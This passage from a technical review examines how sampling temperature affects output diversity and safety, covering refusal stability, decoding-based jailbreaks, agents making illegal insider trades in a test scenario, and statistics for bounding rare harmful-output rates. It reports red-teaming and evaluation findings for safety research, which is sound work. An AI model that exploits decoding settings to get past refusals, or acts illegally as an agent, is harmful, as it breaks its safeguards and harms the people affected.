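$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

which is sequence-level tempering with $T = 1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. With $\alpha = \beta$, the training has the same effect as halving the temperature, and three answers with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% end up at 82%, 9% and 9%.

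If nothing else had changed, sequence-level tempering at $T = 2$ would restore the original proportions exactly. But deployed systems apply temperature token by token, and alignment changes the distribution in other ways. For example, raters disagree, and a single reward score can't represent groups with different tastes. Once training has pushed an answer below worse ones, no temperature can restore its rank.

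However, aligned models aren't always too repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues compared answers from four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large opinion surveys. For three models, the effective number of answers was between a third and two thirds of the human number, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. On programming problems, some models wrote more varied programs than people did. The models' default settings differed, though, so they are hard to compare with each other. Fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 or more human survey answers brought the typical diversity of all four models to within 10% of the human level.

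### Good and bad answers in the same tail

Raising the temperature makes rare answers more likely, whether they are good or bad. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off with two numbers, validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to acceptable answers. Diversity is the entropy-based effective number of acceptable answers, divided by the number that exist. If the task is to name a city, a model that always picked uniformly among all the world's cities would score 1 on both.

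They attribute the trade-off to two failures of calibration in the model's probabilities. A model has good order calibration if every acceptable next token is more probable than every unacceptable one. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is also proportional to the number of acceptable answers it leads to.

To test the model's ranking of tokens, the researchers took a story that Qwen3.5-35B had begun with "In" and forced it to continue with a different candidate token each time. The model finished each story greedily, and a judge model scored the result. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a good story. So did "Obsidian", at rank 201, and "Darth", at rank 35,007. But the token at rank 208 produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." A truncation rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens could not include "Darth" without also including that one. Larger models did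 only slightly better on such tests.

The judge agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time, so its mistakes could account for some of this mixing. Even if the model ranked every good token above every bad one, the judge would mislabel some of each, and the two would appear mixed.

The researchers also built a filter that kept only the tokens labelled acceptable at the first two positions and then let the model continue normally. They compared it with ordinary methods, each tuned for the most diversity at a validity of at least 0.8:

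| Method | Diversity in meaning (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that uses the labels | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature alone | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The gap between 0.25 and 0.40 suggests that the model could write many good stories that changing the temperature alone seldom produces. However, the scores in the first column had a spread of 0.11 to 0.15 around each average, so the ranking of the methods in the middle is uncertain. The filter is impractical because it requires judging a huge number of completed stories.

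Tasks with a known list of correct answers don't need a judge. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for a random US state, a cutoff based on the number of valid next tokens, but not on which ones were valid, achieved full validity and full diversity. The model therefore ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, but its probabilities were too uneven. Raising the temperature evened them out, but it gave a lot of probability to invalid answers before the states became equally likely. For random digits with a limit on their sum, even the cutoff based on the number of valid tokens fell short.

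### Why longer answers lose more

The trade-off gets worse as outputs get longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the valid tokens are the most probable and probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next most probable one.

Suppose a position has two valid tokens, and each token, ranked from most to least probable, is $r$ times as probable as the one before. The probability of an invalid token is then about $r^2$. To keep it at or below 1%, $r$ can be at most 0.1, so the first token must make up at least 91% of the valid choices and the second at most 9%. By the entropy measure, the position has at most 1.36 effective choices instead of 2. Ten such positions give at most $1.36^{10}$, or about 21, effective answers out of 1,024 possible.

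Raising the temperature brings $r$ closer to 1, which brings the probabilities of the two valid tokens closer together but also makes invalid tokens more likely. Real distributions don't follow this pattern exactly, but in the digit experiments, where the researchers could calculate every probability, the trade-off also became steeper as sequences grew from two digits to four.

### The right amount of variety, the wrong answers

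Skobelev and colleagues work out the range of diversity that changing the temperature can produce. Under sequence-level tempering, the effective number of answers never falls as the temperature rises. At temperatures near zero, it approaches the number of answers tied for most probable, usually one. At very high temperatures, it approaches the total number of possible answers. Every effective number in between therefore occurs at some temperature.

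This is less useful than it sounds, because the upper end of the interval consists almost entirely of gibberish. Matching the number also doesn't mean matching the distribution. Skobelev and colleagues give an example with six possible answers, to which the table adds the temperature at which the effective numbers match:

| Answer | Model at T = 1 | Model at T = 1.5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 39% | 30% |
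| B | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| D | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| E | 4% | 7% | 25% |
| F | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At $T = 1.5$ the model has exactly as much variety as the target, yet it gives answer F only one sixth of its target probability. Temperature never changes the ranking of the answers by probability, so F remains the least likely at every setting.

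Raising the temperature token by token can even reduce diversity. The model from the previous section stops at once with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise picks one of 100 equally likely endings. Going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ lowers its effective number of answers from 6.1 to 4.9, because it stops at once more often.

### When more randomness covers fewer good answers

Many uses of a model depend on how many of the good answers it is likely to produce. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) measure this separately from quality. They measure quality as precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution such as human writing, and coverage as recall, the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. Since temperature doesn't change which outputs are possible, they use a version of recall that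 also accounts for how probable the model makes each output.

The theoretical analysis uses a model that gives some good tokens too little probability at one position and gives a little probability to many bad tokens at another. A higher temperature helps correct the first flaw but makes the second worse.

In a small version of that setup, the first position has two good tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At the second, ten good tokens share 99% of the probability, and about 100,000 bad ones share the remaining 1%.

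| T | Picks the rarer good token | Then avoids a bad token | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 24% | 91% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 33% | 9% | 3% |

As temperature rises, the chance of a good answer that uses the rarer token increases slightly and then falls sharply. Verine and colleagues prove that, in their setting, recall eventually falls if the vocabulary is much larger than the set of good tokens, or if the model is already close to the reference.

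They found the same rise and fall in a small model trained to write multiplication problems. On story writing and competitive programming, recall barely improved or didn't improve at all before it fell. For programming, they define recall as the success rate with 100 attempts minus the success rate with one, so anything that makes single attempts more reliable can lower recall, even if the model still solves the same problems.

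One proposed remedy is to train the model for recall and then lower the temperature if precision drops. One such training method raised the small Olmo-1B model's recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged. With a larger Llama model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%.

### Solving problems by repeated attempts

Variety is most clearly useful when a program can check the answers, because one correct attempt is enough. Wu and colleagues gave mathematics, programming and social reasoning problems to four Qwen3 models. They drew 1,024 attempts per problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy attempt. Pooling all the attempts raised the share of problems solved by an average of 7.3 percentage points over the 1,024 attempts at $T = 0.6$ alone. The gain was 13.3 points for the 4B model on AIME 2025,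 a mathematics competition, but only 0.8 points for the 8B model on an easier set where it already solved 97%.

The pooled runs had twelve times as many attempts, which would normally explain a good part of such a gain. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the 4B model 13,312 attempts per AIME problem at a single temperature. After they excluded correct answers reached by guessing, the model solved no more problems than it had with 1,024 attempts. Spreading the attempts over several temperatures raised the share of problems solved by 6.7 percentage points, which is only two problems in a 30-problem competition.

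*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) reports a larger experiment with more modest results. It typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models. On almost every problem, either greedy decoding succeeded and any randomness made success less likely, or greedy decoding failed and the success rate rose with temperature to a single peak, then fell.

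The best possible mix of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Choosing the single temperature to suit the number of attempts removed most of that advantage. For hard problems, making half the attempts at the ideal temperature works about as well as making all of them at a temperature with half the success rate. Splitting the attempts between two temperatures therefore usually helps only if no single temperature gives each of two problems at least half its best success rate. Orly and colleagues found that most problems of similar difficulty do share such a temperature. Spreading attempts evenly over temperatures did slightly worse than using one well-tuned temperature, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune.

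When only one attempt counts, a higher temperature reduces accuracy mainly through a few sensitive tokens. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) define the sampling risk at a position as the model's accuracy when it continues greedily minus its expected accuracy when it samples the next token and then continues greedily. In one word problem, Llama-3.1-8B had to state the price of a pair of cleats. The greedy token, "20", led to the correct total of 115. When the model sampled "30" instead, it wrote "30 - 20 = 10" and got 105.

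Across 100 problems, some of the positions where the model wrote a number had a high sampling risk, and these tended to be the ones where it was most uncertain. A model can decode greedily at these positions and still sample randomly elsewhere. But the researchers chose only problems that greedy decoding had solved, so sampling could introduce errors but not correct any. On problems that greedy decoding gets wrong, a different token at a high-risk position may be the only way to reach the correct answer.

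### Merging an aligned model with its base model

Besides raising the temperature, developers can trade quality for variety by merging the aligned model with its base model, the version before alignment. The base model usually gives more varied answers, so in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) joined the layers nearest the input from the aligned model to the remaining layers from the base model, with no further training. Moving the point where the layers switch from one model to the other changes the balance between diversity and quality.

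They tested 7B versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 on translation and summarisation, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs. For comparison, they ran the unmerged models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Quality held fairly steady up to $T = 1$ and dropped sharply above it. To compare whole sets of settings, they measured the area each set covers on a chart of diversity against quality, where a larger area means a better choice of trade-offs. Merging did significantly better than temperature in 14 of 16 comparisons. The other two, with the Qwen base model on diversity in meaning, were about equal.

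| LLaMA 2, translation | Merged | Aligned model, temperature only | Base model, temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with diversity in wording | 43.8 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Area with diversity in meaning | 17.6 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

The comparison somewhat favours merging because it includes 27 or 31 merging settings but only 11 temperatures, and more points can cover more area. The researchers also gave the aligned models plain text without the chat formatting they normally use, which probably explains why the aligned Qwen model produced worse translations and summaries than its base model. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current ones.

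All of these studies compare diversity with quality, such as accuracy, fluency or similarity to a reference text. They don't estimate how often the extra variety includes a harmful answer, and their prompts, which ask for stories, translations or solutions to mathematics problems, would seldom produce one. Such an estimate is particularly important for merging, because a merged model takes its upper layers from a model without safety training. Sumita and colleagues warn that the merged model may lose some of the aligned model's safety behaviour and recommend testing for this before use, but they didn't measure it.

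## What experiments show about temperature and refusals

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that searching over decoding settings alone could get aligned open models to answer harmful requests. Later experiments measure how much of this effect comes from temperature.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests in plain wording, without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request 20 times without truncation, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

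Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. Many of these changes were small, such as a refusal becoming a refusal with a few hints. Counting partial help as refusal reduced the average share of requests with mixed labels from 25% to 11%.

The table shows how often the label changed between the five answers at a single temperature:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
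|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 13% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 15% | 20% | 23% |

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures in every model, although the increase levelled off early in Qwen 3. Stable labels don't show that a model is safe, because a model that complied with every request would be perfectly stable. Gemma, the most stable of the four models, also had the lowest refusal rate.

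The first column contains nonzero values even though greedy decoding is supposed to give the same answer every time. One reason is that small numerical differences between runs can change the text. Llama's answers were identical in all five greedy runs for 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5's were identical for only 18%.

The judge, which ran at a temperature of 1, was also inconsistent. Among requests whose five greedy answers were identical, it gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at $T = 0$. This noise is present at every temperature, so only the increase from left to right in the table can be an effect of temperature.

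### Why compliance was lowest at T = 1

The models complied with 3.0% of the requests at $T = 1$, the lowest rate at any of the four temperatures, so compliance did not rise along with instability. The study's label counts imply an average of about 6% over all four temperatures, and so about 7% over the lower three.

Incoherent output, the study's suggested explanation, could account for part of the drop, but probably not for a fall by half. In later tests by Howard and colleagues, only 0.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful prompts at $T = 1$ were garbled or impossible to label. Those tests used truncation, though, which removes some of the tokens that cause garbling.

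The mix of requests may matter more. According to the study, 112 of the 876 requests asked for copyrighted material, and 45.9% of the answers to these were compliant. At that rate, these requests would account for most of the compliance in the experiment. If a model recites a memorised text at low temperatures, it is more likely to stray from it at $T = 1$, and the judge might then label the result as partial help. This is only a guess, and a breakdown of compliance by category and temperature would test it. If it is right, the 3.0% has little bearing on requests such as those for weapon instructions.

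Judge noise is a less likely cause of the drop, since the judge would have to make different errors at different temperatures, but it does make the absolute level uncertain. Of the 35,005 answers that two judges assessed, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 2,915 as compliant and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 1,955.

### What happens to greedy refusals

Howard and colleagues measured how often a model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding still refuses it at a higher temperature. They needed a baseline for refusal-gated decoding, a method that returns the greedy refusal instead of sampling.

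The researchers tested seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. With greedy decoding, each model refused between 1,107 and 1,313 of the prompts. For each refused prompt, the researchers sampled ten answers of up to 128 tokens at $T = 1$, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate check identified garbled text.

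On average, 96.8% of the sampled answers were still refusals at $T = 1$, 95.1% at $T = 1.5$ and 91.9% at $T = 2$. The next table gives the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer that didn't refuse:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
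| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Both measures get worse with temperature in every model. The increase ranges from about 1.5 times for Qwen2.5-7B to five times for Llama-3.1-8B, but the models also used different truncation rules. Six models ran with their recommended settings. Llama's default top-p setting turned nearly all of its text at $T = 2$ into gibberish, so the researchers used a different rule that kept its text coherent.

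The failures are concentrated in a minority of prompts. At $T = 1$, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples did not preserve the refusal the model gave under greedy decoding. If every prompt had the same failure rate, 43% of prompts would have produced at least one failure in ten samples. Only 17% did, so some prompts must fail often while most fail rarely or never.

These numbers are not rates of harm, because an answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless, and some of the prompts were innocent ones that the model had refused by mistake. On the harmful prompts alone, coherent non-refusals from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.3% of samples at $T = 1$ to 6.2% at $T = 2$. Over the same range, the share of samples that began with a standard refusal phrase dropped from 72.5% to 47.3%, but most of that drop was offset by more refusals in other wording.

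The design also makes sampling look worse than it is. It starts from prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, where sampling can only remove refusals, and leaves out the prompts where sampling could add them. Averaged over the seven models and three prompt collections, the models refused 87.8% of the prompts that should be refused under greedy decoding and 84.8% when sampling at $T = 2$. Part of this drop of 3 percentage points comes from garbled text, which counts as a failure to refuse.

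Sampling also sometimes produced a harmful answer where greedy decoding gave a harmless answer rather than a refusal. This happened in 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at $T = 2$, depending on the model. The prompts came from safety tests, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably much lower.

The researchers checked their judges against three human annotators on 50 answers. The judges agreed with the human majority on 45 and called the other five refusals when the human majority didn't. The true non-refusal rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the tables.

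### One answer against ten thousand

Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully rose from 1.6% with one greedy answer to 74.0% with 10,000 samples at $T = 1$. The extra samples alone could explain this rise, so the result doesn't rule out that $T = 1$ is safer than greedy decoding for a single answer.

Suppose that each of the 313 requests had a 1.35 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer per sample at $T = 1$. About 74% of them would then produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, as in the experiment. But taking one sample per request would produce 0.04 harmful answers on average across all 313 requests, while greedy decoding produced five. The real probabilities must vary between requests, so this calculation is only an illustration. Isolating the effect of temperature would require comparing the rate of harmful answers under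 greedy decoding with the average rate per sample at $T = 1$.

The more samples a test draws, the more its result depends on what the judge accepts as harmful. In one example from Angell and colleagues, a model responded to a request for help making a fake ID by saying that this was illegal and then listing general steps "for educational purposes". The judge scored the answer 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests at $T = 0.8$ and applied three automatic judging methods. At least one answer was judged successful for 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests, depending on the method. The method that gave 100% only checked whether an answer lacked the usual refusal phrases.

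### Larger models and agents

Most of the models in these experiments are small. *HireWatch* (2026) compared $T = 0$ with $T = 0.7$ on nine models, including several large commercial ones. It tested whether they follow US employment law when an employer's instructions pressure them not to. Under milder pressure, the failure rate rose with temperature by 3 to 4 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 9B, and by less than 1.5 in GPT-4.1-mini. The other six, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, showed little or no change. When the pressure was strong enough to make the three affected models fail often even at $T = 0$, temperature made less difference.

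*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested models with adversarial prompts at $T = 0$, 0.5 and 1. The attack success rate rose with temperature in most models, but by very different amounts.

Large models are sometimes sensitive to temperature, especially when they work as agents, taking actions with software tools. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put seven models in a published scenario where a trading agent can break the law by using inside information. They ran each model 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, without truncation.

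Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B practically never made the illegal trade at any temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5.3% of runs at $T = 0$ and 53.3% at $T = 0.6$, but less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at $T = 0$ to about 30% at $T = 0.7$ and above, with more than half of the rise occurring by $T = 0.3$. Mistral Small 24B made the trade in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures.

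This largely fits the log-odds rule, under which a higher temperature moves a choice between two options towards 50%. DeepSeek and Qwen started near 0% and rose, while Mistral started above 50% and fell. DeepSeek's decline above $T = 0.6$ doesn't fit, so the choice probably involves more than one two-way decision. The rates at $T = 0$ also show that these runs weren't deterministic, because a model that gave the same response to the same prompt every time would score either 0% or 100%.

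The wording of the scenario could matter more than the temperature. At a fixed $T = 0.7$, wording changes that left the moral choice the same moved Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading between 0% and 88.7%. The three models that had never traded illegally also had no violations here, in 27,000 runs between them. Libert and colleagues point out that these models may simply have learned to recognise a well-known test. The runs could also have missed rare violations. With 9,000 runs per model, a model that broke the law once in 5,000 runs on average would still have a one-in-six chance of showing no violations.

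*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. South Korea's institute ran one large commercial model five times at each temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant differences. However, the test had low sensitivity. Its pass rate mixed safety with competence, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. In the main exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

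Repeated runs expose more failures in current agents as well. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks under attack, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of scenarios with one run per scenario, and failed at least once in 11% with ten runs per scenario. If every scenario had carried a 3% risk per run, ten runs would have exposed failures in 26% of them. The failures therefore cluster in a minority of scenarios, as they did with Howard and colleagues' prompts.

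### From a few percent to one in a million

The most consistent result is that a higher temperature makes a model's decisions on the same prompt less predictable. The average rate of harm often rises too, but it can stay the same when the model almost never fails and drop when the model fails most of the time.

These averages reveal little about rare failures, because a few borderline prompts dominate them. Suppose that a model refuses 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding. At $T = 1$, ten of them have a 43% chance of compliance and the other 90 have a chance of one in a million. Under the log-odds rule, going to $T = 2$ has these effects:

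| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 10 borderline prompts | 43% | 46% |
| Each of the other 90 prompts | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Average over all 100 | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The average risk barely changes, but the risk on 90 of the 100 prompts increases a thousandfold. An experiment with ten samples per prompt would hardly reveal this increase, because those 90 prompts would produce only about one failure on average at $T = 2$.

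None of these experiments compares temperatures on prompts where failures are close to as rare as one in a million. Howard and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt at each temperature, and Libert and colleagues drew 300. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000, but only at $T = 1$.

Extrapolating from the measured averages could therefore badly underestimate the number of harmful answers. On harmful prompts, doubling the temperature multiplied Qwen2.5-7B's non-refusals by about 1.4. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each would produce 2,500 harmful answers a day. Doubling the temperature would raise that to about 3,600 if the same factor applied, but to about 2.5 million if the log-odds rule applied.

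## What plain sampling can show before release

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate before release is to sample answers from the model exactly as users will get it and count the harmful ones. This requires no theory of how temperature changes small probabilities, and the uncertainty of the estimate is easy to calculate. But for very low rates, the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical.

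### Setting up the count

The tester first holds constant everything that affects the result: the model version, the temperature, the truncation rule and where the software applies it, the set of prompts, and the judge and its threshold. If any of these changes, the old count applies only to the previous setup.

The judge is easy to overlook, but changing it can change the results. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded one of the judge models, the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become less accurate.

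The prompts should be a random sample of real traffic, with one answer to each. Each sampled answer then has the same chance of being harmful as an answer in deployment, however unevenly the risk is spread over prompts. Drawing 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts produces as many answers as drawing one to each of 100,000, but can be much less likely to find a failure. Both services in the first section fail once in a million answers. For the service whose failures come from unlucky draws, either design has about a 10% chance of finding one. For the service whose failures come from a single rare phrasing, the chance is still about 10% with 100,000 prompts but only 0.1% with 1,000.

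### The rule of three

As before, $n$ independent answers are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have a probability of just 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They advise using it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, it gives an upper limit of 10% for the complication rate, while the exact formula gives 9.5%.

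The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it needn't be 95%.

| Clean samples | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers a day still allowed, at 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.5 million |
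| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 750 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 2.5 |

The test in the last row requires more answers than ChatGPT gave in a day in mid-2025. Showing that a model meets the earlier limit of four harmful answers per trillion would take about 750 billion samples with no harmful answers, or 300 days of ChatGPT's traffic at that rate.

A model's true failure rate also has to be far below the bound for the model to have a good chance of passing. If the rate were equal to the bound, one in a billion, the model would get through 3 billion samples without a failure only 5% of the time. At a third of that rate it would pass 37% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time it would need a rate about 1/58 of the bound.

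The bound applies only to the temperature tested. Suppose 100,000 samples at $T = 0.7$ contain no harmful answers, so the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If every prompt had the same single-token route to harm, the log-odds rule would raise that bound to about 7 in 10,000 at $T = 1$. The maximum number of harmful answers would rise from 75,000 a day to 1.7 million.

### When some answers are harmful

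If the test finds $k$ failures, the usual choice is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^i (1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025 \qquad\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p_L^i (1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

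With no failures, the lower limit is zero. Most statistics packages include the calculation. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that this interval has the advantage of containing the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. However, it is somewhat wider than approximate intervals.

For a test with 100,000 samples, the intervals translate into these daily numbers at 2.5 billion messages:

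| Failures found | Estimate per day | 95% interval per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 92,000 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 630 to 139,000 |
| 10 | 250,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 million | 2.0 to 3.0 million |

The first row ends at 92,000 instead of 75,000 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes the upper limit about $3.7/n$. Both numbers are correct, but a report should state which one it uses. The standard textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ with $\hat p = k/n$, fails here because it gives zero plus or minus zero when there are no failures.

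Treating an upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns. If a team has 1,000 clean answers at $T = 0.7$ and 100,000 at $T = 1$, the bounds are 0.3% and 0.003%. The lower temperature looks 100 times as dangerous only because the team tested it less. Drug regulators have a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, assigning frequencies by the rule of three can make side effects that nobody observed in trials look more common than they are.

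Bayesian methods give an estimate even when there are no failures, by combining the data with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed before the test. But the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. With 100,000 clean samples, two standard priors meant to be neutral give estimates of 12,500 and 25,000 harmful answers a day.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked at systems such as aircraft controls, whose probability of failure must be no more than $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ on a flight of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114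 years.

They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli conclude that testing alone can't establish such low failure rates for real-time software. They allow one theoretical exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than in normal use. Language models are a similar, partial exception because a developer can run many copies at once. Three billion answers is about 29 hours of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, so a large company could generate that many if it were willing to pay.

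Someone would still have to check whether the answers are correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than producing them.

### The floor set by the judge

People can't read millions of answers, so an automatic judge has to do most of the checking. If it catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of answers it flags is

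$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the true failure rate is one in a million and the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, a million samples yield about 1,000 false flags and one true one. Subtracting the expected 1,000 doesn't reveal the true failure, because the number of false flags typically varies by about 32. It would take around 2.7 billion samples for the true failures to stand out from this variation, and the tester would also have to know the false-alarm rate to much better than one part in 1,000.

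Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which solves the expression above for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

They estimate $s$ and $f$ from answers that people have also labelled, and widen the interval to account for errors in those estimates. This works well for common events. In one of their examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The method is impractical for rare harm, because estimating a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about a billion harmless answers labelled by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable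 when the judge is barely more likely to flag harmful answers than harmless ones, since $s - f$ is then close to zero.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. Their false-alarm rates on the harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%, with a median of 26%.

Plain refusals are probably much easier to judge than companion chats. The judge Angell and colleagues used flagged so few of Olmo-3-7B's answers that its false-alarm rate on them was probably no higher than 2 in 100,000. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the kind of answers the test produces.

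### What a second review can repair

A second review can remove most false flags, because they are few compared with the number of samples. People can read 1,001 flagged answers, or a stronger model can check them first. If the second judge's errors were independent of the first's and its false-alarm rate were also one in 1,000, only about one false flag would remain alongside the true one. In practice, an answer that misleads one judge is more likely to mislead another.

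At MagicSchool, 2.5 million automatic evaluations over six months produced 140,000 flags, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues then chose a suitable judge model for each type of failure and rewrote many of the instructions so borderline cases would pass. For most types, they also ran the same judge up to five times and kept a flag only if every run agreed.

On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, these changes reduced the number of flags from 4,002 to 88 and raised the number of real failures among them from 24 to 43. The other 45 flags were false, out of about 52,000 verdicts, a false-alarm rate of just under one in 1,000. The researchers had tuned the judges on the same benchmark, so the rate on new traffic could be higher.

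Reviewing flagged answers can't recover the harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of harmful answers, the rule of three's upper bound becomes $3/(sn)$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge missed four in five harmful answers, 100,000 samples with no flags would be consistent with up to 375,000 harmful answers a day, compared with 75,000 for a judge that missed none.

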